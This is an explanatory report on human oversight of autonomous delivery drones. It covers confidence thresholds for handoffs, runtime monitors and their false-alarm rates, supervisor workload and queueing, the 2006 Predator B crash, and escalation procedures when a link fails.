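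Calibration doesn't make a detector's answers more accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that recalibration can repair confidence while accuracy still falls, and that a threshold tuned on familiar data guarantees no particular miss rate elsewhere. A well-calibrated low score is still enough for a handoff, because it shows that the answer is probably wrong. The harder problem is that detectors in unfamiliar conditions err mainly by missing objects. A detector scores only the objects it finds, so a missed cable has no score, and a rule based on low scores will not refer it to a person.

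### When is it worth asking?

Suppose the software has a probability p of being wrong and the person has a probability h. An error costs L whoever makes it, and the delay while the person answers costs D. If the software decides, the expected loss is pL. If the person decides, it is hL + D. The drone should therefore ask when pL > hL + D, or, dividing by L, when

p > h + D/L.

Suppose the person is wrong 2% of the time (h = 0.02) and the delay is 3% as bad as an error (D/L = 0.03). The drone should then pass the decision to the person when its own chance of error is above 5%, that is, when its calibrated confidence is below 95%.

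This rule fails without any visible sign when the software is overconfident. Suppose the software reports 97% confidence in a group of decisions but gets only 90% of them right. Its reported chance of error is 3%, below the 5% threshold, so it does not pass the decisions to a person. It makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. A person would have made 20, and the delays would have done as much harm as another 30 errors, so failing to pass on the decisions doubles the loss. More generally, software that underestimates its chance of error by a factor of three will not pass a decision to a person until the true chance reaches 15%.

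The value of h should be the person's error rate on the cases the drone sends, which will mostly be difficult. If the supervisor is wrong on 8% of those cases, the threshold rises to 11%. If the supervisor sees the same false position as the software, h may be as high as p, in which case asking only adds delay.

D is small when the drone is hovering with a full battery. When a helicopter is seconds away, D is close to L because the delay may itself cause the collision. Once D/L exceeds 0.98 in this example, the threshold is above 1 and the drone should never ask. D also grows when other requests are already waiting for the same supervisor.

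The drone can also abandon the task, with a loss of R. It should compare the expected losses from deciding alone (pL), asking a person (hL + D) and abandoning the task (R), and choose the smallest. With the figures above, asking has an expected loss of 0.05L. If flying home with the package has a loss of only 0.01L, the drone should do that whenever its chance of error is above 1%, and should never ask. The drone over the garden can therefore usually go home without asking anyone. Handoffs are most valuable when abandoning the task would also bring a large loss or danger, as when a drone with a failing battery has to choose where to come down.

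### Twenty-one false alarms for each true one

A designer might give the drone a separate monitor, rather than rely on a score, to raise an alarm when the software seems to be failing. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of normal cases. If faults are rare, most of its alarms could still be false.

If there is one fault per 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases contain 100 faults and 99,900 normal cases. The monitor flags 95 of the faults and 1,998 of the normal cases, so the chance of a fault after an alarm is only about 4.5%. Even if every fault led to a wrong decision, the chance of a wrong decision would be below the 5% threshold in the example above, so the alarm alone would not justify a handoff.

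If each of the twenty drones in the hypothetical fleet ran this check once a minute, the supervisor would get about 24 false alarms and one true alarm an hour. People who learn that alarms are nearly always false tend to dismiss them, which raises h for the true alarm.

Catching more faults would hardly improve the ratio of false alarms to true ones, because even a monitor that missed no faults would give 20 false alarms for each true one. To get one false alarm per true one, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to just under 0.1%. It is often easier to add a second monitor that must confirm each alarm. If it had the same error rates and the two made their errors independently, there would be fewer than half as many false alarms as true ones, but the pair would miss nearly 10% of faults instead of 5%. The gain would be smaller if both monitors used the same camera.

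### How well can drones recognise unfamiliar pictures?

The 95% and 2% in that calculation are better than what researchers have measured. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studies a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. From about 50 metres, the drone photographs the ground, and a neural network labels each pixel as road, building, tree and so on. The software then ranks spots with no road, car or building nearby. A monitor rechecks these spots in finer detail, starting with the best. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

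On 70 unaltered test images, the basic monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe candidate spots and 11% of the safe ones. With simulated fog, it rejected 66% of the unsafe spots and 20% of the safe ones. With motion blur, it rejected 94% of the unsafe spots but also half of the safe ones. A supervisor's workload would therefore change with the weather even if the number of real dangers stayed the same.

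In every condition tested, the system's landing spots were still safer on average than those reached by deploying the parachute immediately. A stricter monitor, which also rejected spots where the network was uncertain between a safe label and an unsafe one, caught 90% of unsafe candidates in the unaltered images, but the final landing spots were slightly worse because it also rejected more good ones. Another version ran the network ten times with random parts switched off to check whether its outputs varied. This added more than 30 seconds per image and changed the results little. The basic monitor used more detail from the image, which helped more in this study than any measure of the network's uncertainty. Guerin and colleagues concluded that existing monitors were not robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems.

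*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a more encouraging example, though it is a single picture chosen to illustrate the method. The picture was taken at sunset and from an unfamiliar height. The network failed to label much of the road, but a monitor flagged a large part of the missed area.

The newer results are not much better. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended operating conditions. Another used simple properties such as brightness to look for unfamiliar pictures. The third looked for abnormal values inside the software's neural network.

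The runway detector made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all the images. In total they discarded 41% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 18% of the rest, which is little better than discarding images at random. The monitor inside the network did almost as well alone and discarded only 11%. The position monitor is meant to reject images from outside the operating conditions even when the detector gets them right. But Dario and colleagues say that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

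When the researchers added heavy artificial fog, the monitor for unfamiliar images let through errors on only 1% of images. It did this by rejecting about 95% of all images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. Such a monitor is effectively detecting fog, so asking the supervisor about every image would make no sense. The drone should treat the fog as one event and either carry out a contingency action or ask the supervisor once.

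Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained models to classify aerial scenes from one collection of images and tested them on two others. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on the harder collection. They then tried six methods that check each picture separately for distribution shift. At a 95% true-positive rate, the methods had false-positive rates between 83% and 88%, so a drone using them would refer almost every picture to a person.

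Methods that compare a group of pictures with the training data did better, especially with larger groups. But collecting a group takes time, which the researchers left out of their timings. At one picture per second, a group of 16 takes 16 seconds, and a drone cruising at 20 m/s covers 320 metres in that time. Taking 16 pictures in one second wouldn't solve the problem, because they would all show nearly the same patch of ground.

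Groups of pictures are better suited to detecting slow changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, says monitoring should cover both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and gradual ones, such as growing crops. A gradual change rarely needs a response during the flight, so operators could check each day's pictures for one and, if they find one, retrain the software or restrict flights.

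The drone's movements may give an earlier warning than its pictures. Khatiri and colleagues simulated about 5,000 flights around obstacles with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and looked for inconsistent steering commands. These commands preceded 64–89% of unsafe states, depending on the dataset, and the rest came without a clear warning. Between 50% and 74% of the inconsistent commands led to an unsafe state.

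Their detector gave its first warning an average of 46 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, which is enough time for a person to intervene. But the drone was on average only 3.6 metres from the obstacles when the warning came, so it was presumably moving slowly and hesitating. A delivery drone at cruising speed would cover that distance in a fifth of a second. The researchers also designed the flights to produce unsafe states. These are much rarer in routine flights, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false.

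### A check on plans that are safe but wrong

A geofence would not stop a search drone from flying a safe route over an area where the missing person cannot be. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) built a check for such plans in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*. They define a cognition envelope as a check that compares an AI system's decision with outside evidence, then allows the decision, blocks it or refers it to a person.

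In their search-and-rescue system, a drone photographs a possible clue and sends the picture through four stages, all of which use GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

1. The model describes the clue, for example a pair of broken glasses on a rock.
2. It compares the description with that of the missing person. If he is an elderly man who wears glasses, it might rate the relevance as high.
3. It proposes areas to search next, such as two stretches of trail and part of a lake.
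4. It decides whether the drone that found the clue should do the search, whether the task should go to the whole group of drones, or whether a person should review it.

The main check on the plan, which doesn't use a language model, divides the map into cells and gives each a probability. The probability depends on whether the missing person could have walked to the cell from their last known position in the time available, and on how strongly such a person would be drawn to nearby features such as trails or shorelines. The software adds up the probabilities in each search area and adjusts for the area's size to give a score q. A simpler check covers the time and battery power the plan would use.

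The gate then uses two numbers. The rank r is the proposed area's position among all the areas, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ratio ρ is its score divided by the score of the best area. The outcomes are:

- accept, if both r and ρ reach their acceptance thresholds;
- alert, which sends the plan to a person, if it is not accepted but either number reaches a lower alert threshold;
- reject, if neither does.

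The two numbers help detect different mistakes. If the best area scores 0.5 and the next best scores 0.05, the second ranks near the top but is only a tenth as promising. If all the areas are about equally likely, a low-ranked one may be almost as good as the best.

The thresholds depend on how uncertain the probability map is. The measure is normalised entropy,

H = −(1/log n) × Σ q log q,

where n is the number of areas. H is 0 if the person is certainly in one area and 1 if all the areas are equally likely. Each threshold moves in a straight line between a strict value and a loose one:

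threshold = strict + H × (loose − strict).

With made-up values of 0.9 for strict and 0.5 for loose, the threshold is 0.8 when H is 0.25 and 0.6 when H is 0.75.

The looser alert thresholds send more weak plans to a person when the map is uncertain, as Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues intended. But the acceptance thresholds loosen too, so the gate also approves more plans automatically when the map is most uncertain. This makes sense in a search, where an uncertain map means that many areas are worth trying. It would be dangerous for choosing a landing site, where greater uncertainty should make automatic approval harder. A delivery company could use the gate's structure but should not loosen the acceptance thresholds as uncertainty rises.

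The researchers tested the system on ten simulated search scenarios in five American regions, based partly on real cases. Each scenario had seven versions, with changes such as a blurred clue, an irrelevant clue or different weather. The researchers ran each version with five elapsed times, for a total of 350 tests. The language model judged the relevance of clues correctly 57 times out of 60 and wrongly dismissed three relevant clues. The paper attributes its failures to a bird that had flown in front of one clue and to campfire smoke that the model did not recognise as significant.

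The table shows how the gate sorted the plans when the probability map took no account of the new clue.

| Location of the clue | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

When the software first updated the map to reflect the clue, approvals rose in both groups, though the paper shows the new shares only in a chart. The update is reasonable, since a dropped glove is good evidence that its owner was there. But the gate is then a less independent check than it appears, because the software updates the map only if the language model has rated the clue as at least moderately relevant. If the model wrongly attributes a stranger's glove to the missing person, the update raises the probabilities around the glove, and the gate becomes more likely to approve the mistaken plan.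 The model rejected all ten irrelevant clues, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

The results for the gate come from 360 tests, 240 with nearby clues and 120 with distant ones, although the design of the experiment would give 250 and 100. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall pattern but makes the percentages harder to verify.

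The more serious limitation is that nobody reviewed the plans that the gate flagged for a person. The experiment shows how often the gate would refer a plan, but not whether a person's help would improve the search or whether the approved plans were good. A newer language model might well propose better plans, which would change how often the gate intervenes.

The system is also slow for a delivery drone. The language model took 12 seconds per clue on average. The probability check took about 3 seconds for a region of 1 km² and a minute for one of 66 km², on a server with 26 processors. A search drone can carry on with its current task while it waits. A drone flying at 20 m/s would travel over 1.4 km in the 72 seconds the two steps take together for the larger region, so this kind of check suits decisions about where to go next but not what to avoid.

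### What the drone should send

A well-timed request is no use if the supervisor can't tell what the drone needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for effective human oversight. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to intervene. An intervention must also still be feasible. This framework is based on earlier research, not an experiment, but it translates easily into a message with five parts.

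Suppose a drone with a failing battery has to land. There is a playing field 400 metres ahead and a fenced car park directly below.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the playing field free of people? |
| Evidence | A picture of the field taken 3 seconds ago, with unfamiliar shapes marked near one goal; a map of both sites; 100 seconds of battery power left |
| Options | Land on the field, or land in the car park |
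| Deadline | 20 seconds, shown as a countdown |
| Default | Land in the car park, which appears to be empty of people but contains parked cars |

The question should be one the supervisor can answer from the evidence. "Low confidence in landing zone" is a status report, so the supervisor has to work out what question to answer. "Are there people on the field?" is also a better question than "Is the field safe?", because the supervisor may know nothing about the ground or the wind there.

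The evidence should include the picture and its age as well as the software's interpretation. If the message only labels the shapes "probably equipment", the supervisor cannot independently find the mistake. The drone should also give its reason for asking, because the supervisor should look closely at the picture if the object is unfamiliar, but may need a new picture if the first is blurred. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues likewise recommend a brief rationale that the person can act on.

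The drone must offer only options that it can still carry out and that its safety monitors would allow. Including a recommendation may speed up the answer, but it also encourages the supervisor to agree with the software, even though the decision was escalated because the software's assessment was uncertain. In this example, it would be better to list the two sites without recommending either.

The supervisor's deadline depends on the option that takes longest. Flying to the field takes 20 seconds and landing takes another 40, so with 100 seconds of power the drone has to choose within 40 seconds. Allowing 5 seconds for the reply to reach the drone and 15 in reserve leaves the supervisor 20 seconds to answer. A fixed limit for all messages, such as 30 seconds, would be simpler, but here it would use up 10 of the 15 seconds in reserve.

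The supervisor can see from the default what will happen if nobody answers. The default must still be possible at the deadline, and it should be acceptable without further information. Here it would probably damage a car, which is why the question is worth asking, but it avoids the risk of landing on someone. A supervisor with several messages waiting can use the defaults to decide which to answer first, since a drone that will otherwise hit a parked car is more urgent than one that will fly home.

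## Can a remote supervisor step in soon enough?

A well-written request helps only if the answer reaches the drone in time. For a person to prevent harm, seven steps have to fit into the time that the hazard allows:

detection + transmission + noticing + understanding + choosing + return transmission + manoeuvre < time until harm.

The table applies this budget to a fast hazard and a slow one. The fall time is for a drop without air resistance from the height at which the first Amazon drone lost power at Pendleton. Most of the other figures are assumptions.

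| Step | Motors stop at 217 feet | Storm due in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.1 s | Up to 300 s, if the weather station reports every five minutes |
| Transmission to the ground | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Noticing | 2 s | 20 s |
| Understanding | 4 s | 50 s |
| Choosing a response | 2 s | 20 s |
| Return transmission | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Manoeuvre | None possible | 290 s to fly 5 km home at 20 m/s and land |
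| **Total** | **9.1 s** | **681 s** |
| **Time until harm** | **3.7 s** | **1,800 s** |

A drone whose motors have stopped hits the ground before the supervisor has understood the alert. Better training could not prevent the crash, because detection and transmission leave only 2.6 seconds for the supervisor to understand the alert and respond, and the drone cannot manoeuvre without its motors.

In the storm, the supervisor has more than 18 minutes to spare. Detection is the slowest step. A weather station that reported every minute would save up to four minutes, far more than the supervisor could save by reacting faster.

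Extra time does not help if one of the steps is impossible. In Zurich, for example, Matternet's supervisor had no data on the vibration and so could not notice it.

### How many aircraft can one person manage?

The budget assumes that the supervisor is free when the message arrives. With twenty drones, that depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long. Robotics researchers combine the two in an estimate called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

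fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE.

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IE, the interaction effort, is roughly the time a person needs to get it working well again. If a drone needs 90 seconds of attention once an hour, the supervisor can neglect it for the other 3,510 seconds, and the fan-out is 40.

That figure is optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the model assumes the person moves from one robot to the next in sequence and meets no false alarms. Olsen and Goodrich themselves warn that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. They also note that a designer can raise neglect time by slowing a robot down, so a high fan-out does not prove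 that a system is useful.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that aircraft spend waiting for a person:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

IT is the interaction time. WT is the waiting time, which includes the time the supervisor spends dealing with another aircraft and the time before they realise something is wrong.

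To measure delays in remote supervision, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated military aircraft. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Participants took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with an aircraft once they had selected it. Aircraft that had to queue waited another 35 seconds on average. When a participant failed to realise that an aircraft needed help, the average delay was 264 seconds. The researchers counted this last delay only while the participant was doing nothing else.

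Waits reduced the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. If the same percentages applied to the delivery fleet, its fan-out would fall from 40 to between 13 and 26.

This is a rough guide, since only three people used each version of the software and their task was to attack air defences. But the pace was similar, since twenty drones that each send one request an hour produce about ten requests in half an hour, which is between the totals for the two sessions.

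Long lapses when a supervisor seems idle suggest a failure of vigilance, the ability to keep watching when little is happening. Cummings and Mitchell say that awareness can decline through boredom as well as overload. In their experiment, unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, which fits overload better than boredom. But even the quieter session had an event about every four minutes, whereas a supervisor of very reliable drones might wait hours for one.

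### A queue for twenty drones

Suppose the twenty drones send their requests at random times, and each request takes 90 seconds on average, with many shorter and a few much longer. A supervisor who never stopped could handle 40 an hour. If λ is the number of requests per hour, μ is 40 and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the supervisor is busy, queueing theory gives

mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ).

With 20 drones, the supervisor is busy half the time and the mean wait is 0.5/20 of an hour, or 90 seconds. With 30 drones, the mean wait is 0.75/10 of an hour, or 270 seconds, so 50% more drones triples the wait. At 40 drones, the queue grows without limit. The simple fan-out figure is therefore the point where the supervisor can no longer keep up, and a safe fleet has to be well below it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once people were busy more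 than 70% of the time, which corresponds to 28 drones here.

The mean does not show how long some requests wait. With 20 drones, about 9% of requests wait more than five minutes, and with 30 about a third do. If a drone with a failing battery needs an answer within 20 seconds, there is a 40% chance that the supervisor will spend all that time finishing an earlier request, even if the drone's message goes straight to the front of the queue. The supervisor therefore has to be able to drop other work for an urgent message.

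False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. The monitor described earlier produced about 24 an hour across the fleet. If the supervisor spent 90 seconds on each, they would take 60% of the supervisor's time. The existing workload already takes half, so the queue would never clear.

Random arrivals are also the favourable case. If a storm makes all twenty drones send requests at once, the last waits 1,710 seconds (28.5 minutes) for the other nineteen to be handled. The storm budget allows a wait of only 1,119 seconds, so the last seven drones would get their answers too late. A single command sending the whole fleet home would avoid this, provided the drones can land fast enough when they arrive together.

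If four supervisors share 80 drones and whoever is free takes the next request, the mean wait in ordinary conditions falls from 90 seconds to about 8. But the supervisor who answers may know little about that drone and would need time to catch up. Sharing also doesn't help in the storm. If all 80 drones request help at once, the last still waits 28.5 minutes.

NASA slides list an initial goal of one supervisor for four small delivery drones and a long-term goal of four supervisors for 400. At one request for help per drone per hour, those four supervisors would receive 400 requests an hour but could handle at most 160. Keeping them busy only half the time would mean limiting each drone to one request every five hours.

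### What have experiments with several aircraft found?

NASA's Langley Research Center asked people to supervise several simulated aircraft and comment on the displays. Participants said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would need automation to handle the routine work, according to Aerospace America. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. One consultant inferred that supervising more than four would be a problem. But the evidence on ten came from reactions to static mock-ups, and Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, cautioned that the results may not apply to every type of drone.

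Interruptions may impair people's understanding of a situation more than their ability to notice what is happening. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, summarise an earlier experiment in which students watched one, two or three videos of vehicles, and researchers interrupted half of the students. The interrupted students scored significantly lower on what the situation meant, but not on what they had seen. A supervisor who turns from one drone to another could therefore take longer to understand the new situation than the display designer expects.

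Chancey and Politowicz designed a more demanding test of the same problem. People with drone or pilot experience watch recordings of two or four highly automated aircraft while a memory task interrupts them for varying lengths of time. The researchers then freeze the picture and ask where each aircraft is and what it is doing. They needed 25 participants for a good chance of detecting a 15% difference in awareness, planned for 30, and had tested eight by October 2024.

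Other work suggests that the number of aircraft matters less than the work each one requires. NASA's report of a July 2025 meeting of its working group on multi-aircraft operations describes a session on the "effects (or lack thereof)" of fleet size on workload and awareness. DroneLife reports that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. A NASA white paper likewise identifies the need to talk to air traffic controllers, mostly by voice, as a possible barrier to flying several aircraft at once.

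In the OFFSET research project, one commander directed a swarm of up to 250 air and ground robots. Researchers from Oregon State University used body sensors to estimate the commanders' workload. DroneDJ reports that the estimates often crossed the overload threshold, although most commanders coped with the task. According to IEEE Spectrum, overload usually came from having to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch. Adams, whose team did the work, concluded that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought.

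These findings are compatible with NASA's doubts about ten aircraft. The length of the queue depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes, and fleet size affects it only by changing those two numbers. A swarm commander can give one order to a whole group, but twenty drones delivering to different gardens may each need a separate decision. One advantage of delivery drones over air taxis is that a supervisor seldom needs to talk to an air traffic controller about a parcel flight at 200 feet.

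Pilots seem able to supervise four simulated firefighting aircraft if they have the right controls. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that they did so successfully, even in complex situations, using simple commands on a map. In 2026 the air-taxi company Wisk and NASA tested one supervisor with three simulated aircraft, while air traffic controllers worked with their usual tools. Wisk and NASA measured response times, awareness and workload in normal and emergency conditions. Wisk called the exercise successful, but its announcement, as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Wisk, NASA simulate autonomous aircraft management within traditional ATM environment*, includes none of the measurements. Outsiders therefore cannot use the result in a time budget.

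Better alerts may save some time. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles for hazards. They rated their own awareness higher with alerts they could feel, with or without a visual display, than with a visual display alone, and their workload did not increase. But people who feel better informed don't necessarily respond sooner.

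### The lever at Nogales

A crew can have enough time to step in and still fail, as happened in an emergency in 2006. On 25 April, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 66-foot (20 m) wingspan, was patrolling the US border with Mexico for Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot sat in a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles. One controlled the aircraft and the other its camera, but either could take over the aircraft if the other failed.

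Both consoles had the same lever. Its middle position locked the camera's iris on the camera console, but cut off fuel to the engine on a console controlling the aircraft.

At about 3:30 a.m., the pilot's console froze and he transferred control to the camera console. The checklist required him to have a pilot at each console and match the levers before the transfer. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), he said that he was in a "hurry" and did neither. The camera console's lever was still in the middle position, so the transfer stopped the engine.

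| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console. |
| 03:32:58 | The data show the lever in the stop position. |
| 03:33:01 | An engine warning appears on the display. |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture is lost. |
| 03:35:03 | All data from the aircraft stop. |

The system took four seconds to detect and display the engine failure. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The station used the same warning tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB adds that the display showed several warnings in no order of priority. It says the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

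Instead, the crew shut down the ground radio link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb and fly a set route. It could not climb without engine power. It had already switched off its satellite link because it was running on battery power, and it then sank below the radio horizon. By the time an instructor arrived and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, nobody could regain contact with the aircraft. It hit the ground at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody.

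Both interventions made matters worse. Before the transfer, the crew's screen had frozen, but the aircraft was flying normally. The transfer stopped the engine, and cutting the link left the crew unable to restart it. If the crew had cut the link first, the engine would still have been running and the lost-link procedure would probably have worked.

The aircraft glided for about a quarter of an hour, but the crew had usable data for only 126 seconds after the transfer. That might still have been long enough for a crew that understood the problem. In 2004 a US Coast Guard crew accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way and restarted it.

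The pilot's haste was only part of the cause. He had 27 hours on this type of aircraft, and the training records showed no specific instruction in switching consoles. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. The consoles had frozen 16 times since December. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues found many underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed.

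After the crash, software was proposed that would block a transfer while the levers disagreed. That is a better safeguard than a checklist, which people are most likely to skip in an emergency. A delivery fleet could go further by transferring only command authority at handoff, leaving the drone's settings as they are until the new supervisor deliberately changes them.

### Hold, return, land or fly by hand

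A supervisor who could only order a drone to hold, return or land could not have cut the fuel by accident, but could not have restarted the engine either. The drone's own software would have had to restart it.

The main advantage of these high-level commands is that they need to cross the link only once. The drone's software then steadies it and corrects for the wind many times a second. A person flying by hand has to keep sending corrections based on old information. With half a second of delay each way and half a second for the pilot to react, a drone at 20 m/s travels 30 metres between the camera capturing the scene and the drone starting to respond. The pilot also has to work out which way the drone is facing before deciding which way to push the stick. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a new display for supervising fleets, describes this constant translation as a known problem with existing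 interfaces.

Manual flying also takes the supervisor's attention away from the rest of the fleet. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot under direct remote control takes up nearly all of a person's attention, so the fan-out is about one. If the supervisor of the twenty drones spends five minutes flying one by hand, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the others will send a request for help during that time. An operator that wants manual control as a backup therefore needs a second person who can take over either the drone being flown by hand or the other nineteen.

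High-level commands can also be dangerous. "Hold" uses battery power, "return" may send the drone back through a storm, and "land" may bring it down on ground that nobody has checked. At Manassas, the command to land exposed Aurora's prototype to the fault that made it crash.

The NASA slides describe three ways for software to share a decision with a person. It can act and inform the supervisor, propose an action and carry it out unless the supervisor vetoes it, or offer several options to choose from. The veto saves time when the software is right, but the software also goes ahead if the supervisor doesn't respond. In the queue for twenty drones, a 30-second veto period would expire before the supervisor had looked at the proposal about 42% of the time. A veto is therefore much better suited to an action that does little harm if it is wrong, such as returning home early, than to one such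 as stopping the motors.

Even a careful supervisor can do harm by acting on too many alerts. Suppose one alert in 20 is real, and landing at once would then prevent a crash. If one in ten unplanned landings damages something, landing after all 20 alerts prevents one crash and causes two accidents. Whether the landings are worthwhile depends on how serious the crash and the accidents would be, so a safety case needs to count both.

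Helpful software can also encourage unnecessary intervention. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that human oversight can itself introduce errors, and that bad designs create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

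### Which hazards can a person be credited with stopping?

A safety case should rely on the supervisor only if the total time needed to intervene fits within the time available, even when the supervisor is slow or busy. For the fleet of twenty, the average wait is 90 seconds, but covering 99% of requests means allowing for nearly 12 minutes. Urgent messages can be handled sooner only if the supervisor reliably stops other work to deal with them.

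| Hazard | Time available | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|---|
| The motors stop at 217 feet | 3.7 seconds | None |
| A helicopter 2 km away closes at 70 m/s | 29 seconds | None for the avoiding manoeuvre, which the drone must make itself |
| A drone with a failing battery must choose a landing site | 20 seconds for the answer | Little, unless somebody is always free to answer |
| The drone and its map share a wrong position | Possibly the whole flight | None without an independent source of position |
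| A drone vanishes on a route that others are about to fly, as at Tolleson | About seven minutes | Substantial, if the loss triggers an alert and the supervisor can halt launches |
| A storm is due in 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Substantial, if one command can recall the whole fleet |

Operators can test the two larger credits by inserting simulated faults into ordinary shifts without warning the supervisor. An operator would need 59 successes in 59 independent trials to claim, with 95% confidence, that supervisors respond in time in at least 95% of cases. The trials should include busy periods and the end of the night shift, because a supervisor who is rested and expecting a test will probably respond faster than one who isn't.

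## What should happen when the link fails or nobody answers?

Some requests will go unanswered however well an operator trains its supervisors. The supervisor may be busy with another drone, the reply may arrive too late, or the control link may be down. The operator therefore has to decide before takeoff who gets an unanswered request next, how long each person has to respond, and what the drone does while it waits.

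### An escalation ladder

The table shows a proposed escalation ladder for the hypothetical fleet of twenty drones. The time limits are examples, and an operator would have to work out its own from the hazards on its routes.

| Level | Trigger | Time limit | Authority | Default if time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A fault, a lost link or a decision it cannot make alone | Seconds, depending on the hazard | Any contingency action that its safety monitors allow | It carries out the planned contingency action |
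| Remote supervisor | A request from a drone, or a link alert | 20 seconds if urgent, otherwise as stated in the message | Choose among the drone's options; stop launches | The next free supervisor also gets the request, and then the drone carries out its default |
| Operations supervisor | An urgent request that nobody answered, a missing drone, or similar faults on two drones | 2 minutes | Stop launches; recall part or all of the fleet | Launches stop automatically |
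| Traffic service or air traffic control | A drone leaves its plan or stops reporting its position | As soon as software or staff detect it | Warn other operators; direct crewed aircraft where controllers provide a service | Other operators avoid the area where the drone may be |
| Person with authority to ground the fleet | Nobody can rule out a fault common to several drones | Before the next launch | Ground the fleet and later release it | The fleet stays on the ground |

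A request about a landing site should not go to traffic services or air traffic controllers. A traffic service cannot choose a site for another company's drone, and a controller may not know that the drone exists. According to the FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2022), air traffic control provides no services to drones below 400 feet, and the remote pilot must intervene if a fault threatens safety. Traffic services and controllers are on the escalation ladder because they can warn or move other aircraft.

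Some American operators might have nobody at the second level, because the FAA's proposed Part 108 would require flight coordinators only where the aircraft's design makes them necessary. An operator without one would have to send urgent requests to the operations supervisor, who is not required to be watching any aircraft, or use drones that never need an urgent answer.

### From an unanswered request to a landing

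Suppose a drone is 5 km from its nest when a battery cell starts to fail, leaving enough power for 180 seconds of flight. Flying home would take 250 seconds. The operator has prepared two landing sites, the flat roof of a depot 1,200 metres away and a meadow 400 metres away in the opposite direction. Landing takes 40 seconds at either, and the drone keeps 30 seconds of power in reserve.

The roof is the default because the public cannot reach it, whereas they can walk across the meadow. Workers sometimes go onto the roof, but the supervisor can check a camera that overlooks it.

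| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone turns towards the roof and asks its supervisor whether anyone is on it. The operator's software sends the new route to the traffic service. |
| 20 s | The supervisor has not answered. The next free supervisor also gets the request. |
| 40 s | Nobody has answered. The operations supervisor gets an alert and has two minutes to decide whether other drones with the same type of battery may launch. |
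| 45 s | The drone can no longer reach the meadow and keep its reserve. |
| 60 s | The drone arrives above the roof and checks it with its own camera. |
| 100 s | The drone lands on the empty roof with 80 seconds of power left. |

The 45-second limit accounts for the drone moving away from the meadow while it waits for a reply. After t seconds it is 20t metres further away, so flying to the meadow would take 20 + t seconds and landing another 40. Including the t seconds already flown, that uses 60 + 2t seconds of power. The drone can use 150 seconds of power without touching its reserve, so t cannot exceed 45. The reply needs 5 seconds to reach the drone, which leaves the two supervisors 40 seconds to answer.

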